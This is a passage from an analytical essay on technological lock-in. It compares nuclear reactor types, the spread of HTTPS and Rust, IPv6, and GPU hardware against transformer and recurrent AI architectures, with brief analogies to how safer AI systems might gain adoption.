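Builders learned from experience, though perhaps less than the idea of lock-in suggests. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second lowered it by another 4 percent. If so, a rival could have gained most of the benefit by finishing two plants, but it was hard to find someone to pay for two full-size plants at the higher price.

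France had its own gas-cooled graphite reactor and hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear agency, would spread it across the continent. But US subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. Cowan also writes that American orders persuaded Europeans that light water was a breakthrough, and when Europeans gave up their own designs, American utilities took this as further evidence. Listeners in Music Lab similarly took download counts as a guide to which songs were good.

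Some rival reactors were still small when the light water market took off. In 1967 France started up a 70-megawatt reactor with a heavy water moderator and gas cooling, and Britain started up a 92-megawatt heavy water prototype similar to CANDU. The average light water reactor ordered in 1968 was at least ten times that size.

Britain's gas-cooled reactors also started early, however. Calder Hall, which made plutonium for weapons and electricity for the grid, opened in 1956, a year before the light-water reactor at Shippingport. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. Light water's head start was therefore more in funding and manufacturing than in supplying electricity, and gas-cooled reactors lost despite leading the early civilian market.

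Pressurized water reactors became the predominant type in the 1970s and have continued to increase in number, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Boiling water and heavy water reactors are the next most common, but their numbers have fallen in recent years. HolonIQ's *Number of operable nuclear reactors globally by reactor type, 2023* (2023), which uses International Atomic Energy Agency figures, counts more than 300 pressurized water reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* gives a world total of 443 reactors in November 2026, and its ten most recent construction starts show that the pattern has changed little.

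| Type | Reactors started | Net capacity (megawatts) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized light water | 7 | 8,131 | 84% |
| Boiling light water | 1 | 300 | 3% |
| Heavy water | 1 | 630 | 7% |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | 1 | 600 | 6% |

The boiling water reactor is at Darlington in Canada. Canada's choice of a light water design for a new plant is notable because the country used heavy water for decades while most others chose light water.

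### Whether light water was worse

Cowan called a technology "superior" if it would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive. Calling a rival reactor superior is therefore a claim about how versions nobody built would have performed after decades of development. Evidence from the reactors people built is mixed.

In operating records up to 1987, heavy water plants produced a larger share of their maximum output than light water plants. Cowan noted that the figures did not allow for differences in regulation. Light water looked much better when the figures were averaged by country, largely because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants so well, but it still trailed heavy water. Management evidently mattered as well as design. Light water operators have also had much more time to improve since then, and in 2025 the average plant, counting all types, produced 83.7 percent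 of its maximum output.

Britain tested gas cooling on a large scale. In the 1960s it chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), developed from the Calder Hall design, over American light-water reactors. It ordered the first station, Dungeness B, in 1965, but the station did not supply electricity until 1983. *Two British Errors*, an influential article by the economist Henderson, counted the AGR as one of the two. Cowan reported that the AGRs later became very reliable and had looked better than other types since the mid-1980s.

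Soft Machines partly defends the AGR on cost. In 1980 the government expected the AGR station at Torness to cost £1.1 billion, not very different from the final cost of Sizewell B, Britain's first large pressurized water plant, and each took eight years to build. But this compares a forecast with a final bill. It also compares one of the last AGRs, built after Britain had learned from the earlier ones, with the first British plant of its kind. The similar costs therefore do not suggest that the AGR was cheaper.

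The essay also attributes Britain's choice to lock-in. British engineers had world-leading skills in gas-cooled reactors, took pride in them, and doubted the safety of pressurized-water reactors. Alan Cottrell, the government's chief scientific adviser from 1971 to 1974, pressed the safety concerns especially forcefully. Britain's experience weakens the claim that gas-cooled reactors would have won a fair contest, but it also shows that a country can become attached to whichever design it develops first.

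Light water reactors became safer after accidents. US regulators demanded better operator training and instruments after Three Mile Island. After Fukushima, they ordered plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for a total loss of power, and to fit stronger vents on boiling water reactors similar to Fukushima's. These were add-on safety measures that owners could apply to existing plants.

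Manufacturers also redesigned the reactor itself. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) describes two light water designs, Westinghouse's AP-600 and General Electric's SBWR, that would cool the core in an emergency by gravity, natural circulation and stored energy. The rival gas-cooled and sodium-cooled designs in the same assessment offered similar passive cooling, so buyers could now get a good part of what made the rivals attractive from a light water reactor. Three of the ten reactors in the table above are descendants of the AP-600 or the SBWR.

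### What is known about safety at scale

The best evidence for the gas-cooled design comes from HTR-PM, a Chinese demonstration plant with two small reactors that share a turbine. In August and September 2023, operators cut the power supply to each reactor in turn while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat. According to the German reactor safety organization GRS, this stopped the helium blowers and the pumps that supply water to the steam generators. World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* reports that the reactors cooled without human intervention or emergency cooling systems. Temperatures stabilized within 36 hours, according to NucNet. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* calls the tests the first such demonstration at commercial scale.

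Japanese researchers ran a harsher test on a smaller reactor. At power levels of 9 and 30 megawatts, they stopped the helium flow and disabled the systems that control the chain reaction. The reaction restarted by itself before passive features stabilized the reactor, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of forced coolant LOFC joint project extended to 2027*. In another test at 9 megawatts, they also switched off the cooling around the reactor vessel, and the reactor again remained stable.

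These tests are strong evidence about one kind of accident, but they show much less about the safety of a large fleet, which would also face fires, leaks, bad maintenance and manufacturing defects. The passive cooling also depends on the reactors being small. Matching one 1,117-megawatt pressurized water reactor would take 14 gas-cooled units of 80 megawatts each, and a country would have to inspect and operate all of them.

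Accident records cannot show which design is safer either. US utilities asked that new light water designs suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation. To be 95 percent confident from its record alone that a new type meets this standard, operators would need about 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. Today's 443 reactors together would take almost 680 years to accumulate that many. Regulators therefore have to rely on physics, component tests and computer models for both light water reactors and their rivals. Small gas-cooled reactors would probably withstand a loss of cooling better than the large light water plants of the 1970s, but it is unclear whether they would be safer overall than a new light water plant with passive cooling.

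### The late entrants in 2026

Gas-cooled reactors have made the most progress. HTR-PM entered commercial operation in December 2023, and on November 6, 2026, China National Nuclear Corporation announced that construction had started on a 660-megawatt successor at Xuwei. According to World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026), two light water reactors alongside it will make steam, which the gas-cooled reactor will heat further for a petrochemical complex.

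In November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The permit was the country's first for this kind of reactor in nearly 60 years and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026). The Texas plant, like the one at Xuwei, would sell high-temperature steam as well as electricity. Lindberg had suggested this route, in which a new design gains experience in a niche where the incumbent is weak before competing for ordinary power stations.

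Sodium-cooled reactors have a longer and less successful history. Britain's prototype at Dounreay, commissioned in 1974, never reached half its intended output. Falling uranium prices then removed much of the reason to build reactors that make their own fuel, and the prototype closed in 1994. According to the World Nuclear Association, India's sodium-cooled prototype is the only reactor now under construction that builders have worked on continuously for more than ten years. Molten-salt reactors, which use liquid salt as the coolant and often dissolve the fuel in it, are less developed. China has been running a small experimental one in Gansu province since 2023.

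### Technical, regulatory and commercial barriers

The barrier for sodium-cooled reactors was largely technical, since the design had reliability problems in a submarine and again at Dounreay. But heavy water and gas-cooled reactors worked for decades, so technical difficulty explains only part of their defeat.

As light water reactors spread, US regulation became a barrier to other designs. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the existing rules were developed around large light water plants, and that in 2019 Congress ordered a framework for other designs. The new rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Before then, developers of molten-salt or gas-cooled reactors needed numerous exemptions. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that officials expect the new rule to shorten reviews to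 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. This forecast comes from the agency that wrote the rule and excludes the much larger cost of building a plant.

The Texas permit suggests that the older rules hindered new designs but did not prohibit them. Dow's subsidiary applied in March 2025, more than a year before Part 53 took effect, and the regulator reviewed the plant on an 18-month schedule under an earlier framework for new designs. Regulation can also help a safer design. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the Xe-100 is expected to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for conventional light water reactors. A smaller zone lets the owner build next to a factory that needs steam. The buyer then benefits from a design that is safer for neighbors, but only if the regulator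 accepts the safety evidence. A regulator could do the same for AI by allowing a demonstrably safer system into uses that are closed to other systems.

The commercial barrier was probably the largest, and it came first. Light water reactors had Navy funding, two manufacturers willing to absorb early losses, and customers who treated one another's orders as proof of quality. China helps show how much US rules matter, because its government has paid to develop gas-cooled reactors and does not depend on American licenses. Even so, six of its seven most recent construction starts are pressurized water reactors.

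Accidents have not helped the rivals much. Lindberg found that neither governments nor utilities were pushing for other designs, and thought that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear construction altogether. Germany, for example, has closed all its reactors. A disaster with the dominant kind of AI system might likewise not send customers to the builders of a safer one.

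Dow has a construction permit and support from a federal demonstration program, but still has not decided whether to build its plant. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and says the choice will depend on competitiveness, readiness to build and whether it can afford the capital.

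## Encrypted web traffic and memory-safe programming languages

Two safer technologies in computing gained ground long after their rivals had become standard, partly because websites and software makers could switch one piece at a time. A utility could switch to a safer reactor only by building another plant. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages, has replaced plain HTTP for most browsing. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust, which prevent a common family of security flaws, have replaced C and C++ less completely. Developers increasingly use them for new code but have left most old code as it is.

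### Why most websites went without encryption

With plain HTTP, a web page crosses the network as readable text. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi router or an internet provider, can read or alter it. HTTPS prevents both. When a browser connects, the site's server sends a certificate, in which an organization called a certificate authority vouches that the server controls that web address. The browser checks the certificate, and the two computers agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt what follows and detect tampering. A dishonest site can still get a certificate, since the authority checks only who controls the address.

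Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s. Banks and shops adopted it because they lost business when card numbers were stolen, but newspapers and hobby sites had much less reason to. They had to buy a certificate, install it correctly and remember to renew it, while most of the benefit went to readers, who rarely noticed. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of who used free certificates in their first year, attributes the long delay in adoption to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives.

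Encryption could cost a site money. The Intercept (2014) explained that an encrypted page cannot embed content from unencrypted sites, so a publisher whose advertising network did not support HTTPS had to find another network before encrypting its pages.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

In 2012 Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla began planning a free certificate authority, which Aas, Barnes and colleagues describe in *Let's Encrypt* (2019). The service opened in late 2015 under a nonprofit, with help from Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and others. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it accounted for more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted authorities combined.

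Automation probably mattered as much as the price. A program on the site's server requests a certificate from Let's Encrypt, receives a random string, and publishes it at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the string from outside to confirm that the requester controls the site, then issues the certificate. The same program renews it every few months. A hosting company could therefore encrypt all its customers' sites without asking them to do anything, as WordPress.com did in 2016. Existing browsers accepted the certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established authority, had vouched for Let's Encrypt.

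Google and the browser makers gave site owners selfish reasons to switch. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in August 2014. In January 2017 its Chrome browser started labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every HTTP page. Browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol, only on encrypted connections.

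The shares below are of pages loaded in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Aas gave the August 2016 figure in a conference talk that Linux.com reported in *Let's Encrypt: Every Server on the Internet Should Have a Certificate*. The other figures are Mozilla statistics that Let's Encrypt published.

| Date | Encrypted page loads | What had recently changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | just under 40% | Let's Encrypt opens |
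| August 2016 | 45.5% | Hosting companies begin encrypting customers' sites in bulk |
| End of 2016 | 46% | |
| End of 2017 | 67% | Chrome labels unencrypted login and payment pages |
| End of 2018 | 77% | Chrome labels all unencrypted pages |
| February 2020 | 81% | |

The search bonus seems to have done little on its own, since the encrypted share was still below 40 percent more than a year after the bonus began. The share grew fastest in 2017, after free certificates had become easy to get and just as the warnings began, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. The two also depended on each other. Before Let's Encrypt, a warning on every HTTP page would have embarrassed the owners of millions of small sites, who had no cheap way to fix the problem, and browser makers would have had trouble defending the warning.

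Counting page loads also gives popular sites more weight than small ones, and popular sites could always afford certificates. The number of certificates issued is therefore better evidence of what Let's Encrypt did for small sites.

Google's figures for Chrome are higher, reaching 95 to 99 percent by about 2020 and growing little since. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to routers, printers and internal company sites, which cannot easily get a public certificate. In October 2025 Google announced that a year later Chrome would start asking users' permission by default before opening unencrypted public sites. The change would inconvenience very few people by then, which is presumably why Google could make it.

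### What a memory error is

Software that encrypts traffic can have security flaws of its own. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that many HTTPS servers used. A visitor could send the server a short message, describe it as a long one, and get back the message plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. OpenSSL is written in C, a language that lets a program read past the end of its data.

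Another common memory error, called use-after-free, takes only four lines of C:

```c
char *name = malloc(16);   /* reserve 16 bytes of memory */
strcpy(name, "Ada");       /* store a name there */
free(name);                /* give the memory back */
printf("%s\n", name);      /* read it anyway */
```

After the third line, another part of the program may start using those 16 bytes. The fourth line might still print "Ada", print part of someone's password, or crash the program. In a larger program, an attacker who can influence what goes into the reused memory can sometimes take over the device. A C compiler will build this program, perhaps with a warning. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects the equivalent code.

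Languages such as Java also prevent these errors, but they clean up memory while the program runs, which reduces the speed and control that an operating system needs. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs, so it can replace C even in operating systems. Rust programmers must put operations the compiler cannot check, such as calls to a C library, in a block marked "unsafe".

As with HTTPS, the people who choose the technology don't bear most of the harm. A memory error in a phone harms its owner, while the phone's manufacturer has decades of working C code and staff trained to write more of it.

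### How Android reduced its memory flaws

Google added Rust to Android's system code in 2021, when memory errors made up about 70 percent of the operating system's high-severity flaws (TechRadar, *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities*). Memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In Google's latest figures, memory errors fell below 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

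Google did this by concentrating on new code rather than rewriting most of its old code. This works because engineers keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code. Suppose a system contains 800 hidden memory flaws and engineers fix a quarter of those remaining each year. If new C++ code adds 200 flaws a year, the total stays at 800. If the new code adds none, the total falls to 600 after one year and 190 after five. Android's yearly count of memory flaws fell by a similar proportion between 2019 and 2024, although its developers still wrote some C++.

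Rust can explain only part of that decline. ThreatDown, a security company, notes that the count has fallen every year since 2019, but Google's chart shows very little new Rust before 2023. Much of the early improvement must have come from other measures, such as using Java and Kotlin where possible and testing C++ more thoroughly. The amount of new Rust code matched that of new C++ in 2024 and slightly exceeded it in 2025.

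Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as Android's C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. With only one flaw to go on, the true rate could plausibly be almost five times as high, but that is still only about 1 flaw per million lines, against roughly 1,000 for C and C++. A more serious weakness is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, though it would take a very large number of undiscovered Rust flaws to close the gap.

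Google's engineers had expected Rust to improve security, but they found that it also made them faster. They withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also spent about 25 percent less time in review. Google compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, but it did not assign the language at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of components teams chose to write in Rust.

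These savings give a company a reason to adopt Rust even if it doesn't care about other people's security. But they were not obvious at first. The review-time advantage grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects that Android's developers had become better at Rust. Someone had to fund that learning first, and Google could because it owned the whole platform and would get the later savings.

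Governments have encouraged the same change without requiring it. The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in allied countries asked software makers to publish plans for moving to them. CISA and the FBI later said that makers of existing products should have a plan by January 1, 2026. Android's count had been falling for three years before the first of these documents, so official guidance cannot explain Google's success, though it may matter more to companies that had not started.

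### AI agents and the cost of moving old code

A policy that covers only new code leaves an enormous amount of C and C++ in use. Software companies have traditionally avoided rewriting old programs because a rewrite takes years, customers see little benefit, and the new version loses fixes accumulated in the old one. In 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) made some rewrites much cheaper.

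The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Most of it was written in Zig (535,496 lines), a newer language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. Bun's developers repeatedly had to fix use-after-free errors and memory leaks. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving all the Zig code to Rust in 11 days in May, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at peak. The AI use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

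Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the work. If each cost $200,000 a year, the AI bill was a little over a quarter of what they would have cost, not counting Sumner's own time. The larger benefit was probably that Bun did not have to stop fixing bugs and adding features for a year. Sumner writes that the team would never have accepted such a pause, and would otherwise have kept repairing the old code.

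The agents translated the program file by file. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. Bun also had an unusually good set of tests, with more than a million checks that could run unchanged on either version. Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Several came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's `assert` check always runs the code inside it, while Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of the finished product. One such line contained code that a feature needed, so the feature broke for users but worked in the developers' test builds.

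Translating Bun into Rust did not make all of it memory-safe. About 4 percent of the new code is in unsafe blocks, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. The AI reviewers caught one use-after-free error in the Rust code that the compiler had missed because a C library was still using the freed memory.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects that the tests are a poor guarantee for a million lines that no person has fully reviewed, because they failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version. Kelley also argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, whatever the language. That is a fair criticism of the comparison between the two versions. Bun's first Rust release fixes 128 bugs found in its last Zig release, but the Rust code also went through 11 rounds of AI security review and new round-the-clock automated testing. The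 Navy's keyboard experiment had a similar flaw, since its results did not separate the effect of the Dvorak layout from that of the training.

Some of the improvement seems to come from the language. Building the same project 2,000 times used 6.7 gigabytes of memory in the old version and 0.6 in the new one. The team had tried to fix the memory leak behind this difference in Zig, but wasn't confident enough to release the fix because Zig has no equivalent of Rust's automatic cleanup.

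GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent was slower and more cautious. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI use cost about $120,000 and that Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the rewrite, spent roughly three weeks working on it. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The agents replaced one component at a time, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 separate changes. Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, but Jovanović notes that no person read all of the new code.

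Neither project started from C or C++. GitHub switched from TypeScript, which was already memory-safe, mainly so that other programs could embed Copilot. The two rewrites are therefore good evidence that changing languages takes less work than it used to, but weaker evidence that this is true for the old C programs where memory safety matters most, many of which have poor tests. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, adds that some of an old system's requirements exist only in other teams' expectations and the memories of long-serving staff. An agent that works from the code alone will miss them.

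Checking the result now takes up a larger share of the work. Microsoft's .NET team used a coding agent for ten months on a large, old codebase and merged 535 of the agent's 878 proposed changes. According to daily.dev, which summarized the team's account, the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. A Microsoft job advertisement nevertheless stated the goals of having one engineer convert a million lines a month and eliminating the company's C and C++ by 2030. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* praises the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize such systems in months.

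Easier switching does not favor safety in particular. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's reaction to the Bun port: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." Hashimoto also called Rust expendable. A company that can leave an unsafe language in two weeks can leave a safe one just as quickly when something more convenient appears. Easier switching helps a late arrival enter the market, but it then has to remain the better choice for its adopters.

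### Four conditions, and the contrast with IPv6

In both successes, the new technology worked alongside the old one, a few organizations could make it the default, the cost of converting fell, and people could measure the problem. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, benefited much less from these conditions. Engineers published it in 1995 because the existing system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Thirty years later, a little under half of Google's users were connecting with it.

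| Condition | HTTPS | Rust in Android | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with the old system | Same pages, same browsers | Can call existing C code | Needs translation or two systems side by side |
| Who could set a default | A few browser makers and hosting companies | Google | Thousands of separate networks |
| Cost of converting | Fell almost to zero | Modest for new code, falling for old | Still considerable |
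| What people could measure | Share of traffic left exposed | Number of memory flaws each year | Address shortage, which sharing partly hides |

Compatibility seems to be the most important of the four. A site could adopt HTTPS, or a team could write one component in Rust, and benefit regardless of what others did. But a device with only an IPv6 address cannot connect directly to a server with only an IPv4 address, so a network that adopted IPv6 early had to keep running IPv4 or translate between the two, and it gained little until others followed. Networks that shared one IPv4 address among many devices as a workaround also had less reason to convert.

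Compatibility also makes the distinction between add-on safety and a rival design less sharp. HTTPS is almost purely an add-on, since it encrypts the same web pages. Rust is a rival to C, but the two can run in the same program, so Google could introduce Rust one component at a time without having to overcome C's whole lead at once. Developers might introduce a new kind of AI system in a similar way if it could take over single tasks inside products that otherwise still run on today's models.

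Gatekeepers seem to matter even where compatibility is poor. Mobile operators such as Jio in India and T-Mobile in the United States, which could change the network and the settings on their customers' phones together, were among the fastest adopters of IPv6. But a gatekeeper also needs a reason to act and a way to defend the decision. Google could count memory flaws each year and show that its policy was working. Browser makers could measure only exposure for HTTPS, but everyone could agree on whether a page was encrypted. People agree much less on whether an AI model's answer has harmed someone, so a company that made a safer model the default would find it harder to show that the change had helped.

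## Graphics chips and the transformer

Google could add Rust to Android one component at a time because the new code ran on the same phones as the old. But a new kind of AI system might not run well on the chips that today's models use. Most leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most AI researchers train them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia first sold for video games. The transformer may have won because it was the best design available, in which case a safer rival would only need to work better. If it won because it suited the chips people already had, a safer rival might also need its own chips and software.

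### What a transformer computes

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A transformer starts by turning each token into a list of several thousand numbers, then updates the lists in a few dozen layers. Each layer has two steps. The first, called attention, compares each token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. In "Ana dropped the vase and it broke", attention can bring information about the vase into the numbers for "it". The second step multiplies each list by large tables of numbers, called weights, learned in training. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to score every possible next token.

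Almost all of this computation is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. Multiplying a list of 4,000 numbers by a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns takes 16 million multiplications, which a chip can do in any order. An ordinary processor has a small number of powerful cores, while a GPU has thousands of simple ones that work at the same time.

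The benefit is greatest in training. The developer already has the whole text, so a GPU can work on every position at once. Older recurrent networks had to finish one word before starting the next, which left much of a GPU idle. The transformer's weakness is long texts, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million.

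Nvidia released its CUDA software in 2007 so that programmers could use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Nvidia and outside developers have since written a large collection of fast routines for it, which most researchers use indirectly through tools such as PyTorch. CUDA is made for Nvidia's chips, so it produces both increasing returns and a switching cost. More users mean more people writing and fixing CUDA code, and a team that moves to another company's chips has to adapt its programs.

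*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (Kishnani, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from GPUs to TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The team had to replace PyTorch with the JAX framework and change how the program divided the model among chips and named the model's parts. The model was also Google's, so this should have been one of the easier moves.

### The hardware lottery

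*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea succeeds because it fits the existing hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. An early example of an idea that lost is the programmable computer Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because nobody could make the parts precisely enough, and engineers had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

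Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the methods they needed by 1989. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight after an error, dates from 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But ordinary processors handled instructions one after another and fetched data through a single channel to memory, which made networks with many layers impractical to train. Companies did build parallel computers in the 1980s, but most, including the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to the logic languages LISP and Prolog. Chips made for neural networks had too few buyers to fund repeated redesigns.

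The missing buyers came from the video game market. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs, which were already cheap and plentiful, were good at the multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This history is good evidence that hardware can hold back a better method for decades. It is weaker evidence that hardware determines which method finally wins, because neural networks did win. Their main rival, symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, lost even though it had the popular programming languages, the trained students and the special computers for most of the period up to the mid-1990s. Hardware was also not the only thing missing in 1989, when there were no huge digital collections of text and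 images to train on. But gamers happened to want chips with the properties that neural networks needed. A method that needs a different kind of chip may not benefit from such demand.

Hooker argues that specialized AI chips have since made unusual ideas more expensive to try. For example, capsule networks, which researchers designed to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This clearly put their designers at a disadvantage, but nobody knows whether capsule networks would have been better on other chips, and Hooker accepts that such questions are hard to answer. Hooker also doubted that making networks ever larger would keep improving them, but larger networks went on to become far more capable.

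*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) extends the argument to a "software engineering lottery", in which engineers' skills, tests, specifications and development tools influence which AI agents work well in practice. Companies then adapt all of these to the agents they have chosen. This is a plausible source of increasing returns, but the paper does not measure it. Agents also counteract this effect, because they can cheaply translate software from one system to another, as they did for Bun.

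### Who depends on Nvidia

How dominant Nvidia looks in 2026 depends on who is counted. The market share below comes from *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, and the other figures come from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Market for AI chips, August 2026 | about 90% |
| Mentions of AI chips in research papers, projected for 2026 | 91% |
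| OpenAI's disclosed contracts for computing capacity | 10 of 26 gigawatts (38%) |
| Anthropic's disclosed contracts for computing capacity | 1 of 6 gigawatts (17%) |

The contracts are mostly for future deliveries. Of the 16 gigawatts OpenAI has agreed to buy from suppliers other than Nvidia, 10 are for a custom Broadcom chip that had not shipped in volume by July. Even so, the largest customers are evidently much more willing to leave Nvidia than ordinary researchers are.

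Developing a chip to replace Nvidia's can save money for a very large buyer, but not for a small one. Nvidia's best chips cost about $30,000 each, and its profit margin is around 75 percent. A company that buys 100,000 of them pays $3 billion, of which about $2.25 billion is margin. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years. Even if the chip and its software now cost ten times as much, a buyer of that size could save money by switching. A university group that buys 50 chips for $1.5 million could not, so it stays with CUDA.

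Google has gone furthest. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI divides estimated sales of each chip among the main owners and compares chips by peak speed, which leaves out differences in memory and software. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier model, on TPUs with JAX, so a leading company can do without CUDA.

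Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It reported in 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Alternatives to Nvidia's chips are also becoming available to other companies. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026), Amazon plans to sell Trainium to outside customers, and Google's parent company has nearly 100 customers for TPUs.

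US export controls give Chinese companies another reason to switch, because they limit which Nvidia chips those companies can buy. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose own documents showed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia hardware, but reportedly used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4 and runs it on Huawei's. More than 40 percent of the models had no public evidence of which chips their developers had used, so each chipmaker's true share is uncertain.

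Nvidia's lead therefore looks like lock-in for small users and much less so for very large ones. But TPUs, Trainium and Ascend chips all specialize in the same matrix multiplications as Nvidia's, so competition among chipmakers does little to help an AI design that needs different arithmetic.

### Transformers and their rivals

The main alternative to the transformer is an improved form of the older recurrent network. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each token. State-space models such as Mamba, and close relatives such as Gated DeltaNet, use updates simple enough for a chip to compute many steps in parallel during training. They also save memory. In one 7-billion-parameter design, a standard attention layer stores 485 times as much data as a Gated DeltaNet layer after 32,000 tokens.

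But a recurrent model's fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with short pieces of code. Transformers were nearly perfect at looking up one entry in a long list but failed at tracking a value through a long series of changes, and recurrent models did the reverse. Hybrids, which use both kinds of layer, did well at both tasks.

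Merrill and colleagues also trained each design on ordinary text at seven sizes, with the same data and settings. The table gives average prediction error on math, code and question-answering benchmarks, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

| Design | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
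| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.677 |
| Hybrid (three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer) | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.669 |

The hybrid's lead over the transformer falls from 7 percent at the smallest size to 2 percent at the largest. Models labeled as the same size also had different numbers of parameters, and the "760 million" hybrid had over 930 million. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) reports a similar narrowing for another hybrid, which scored 40.9 percent to the transformer's 39.3 percent at 100 million parameters, and 44.0 percent to 43.7 percent at 230 million.

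To correct for size, Merrill and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.22 + B/D^0.22

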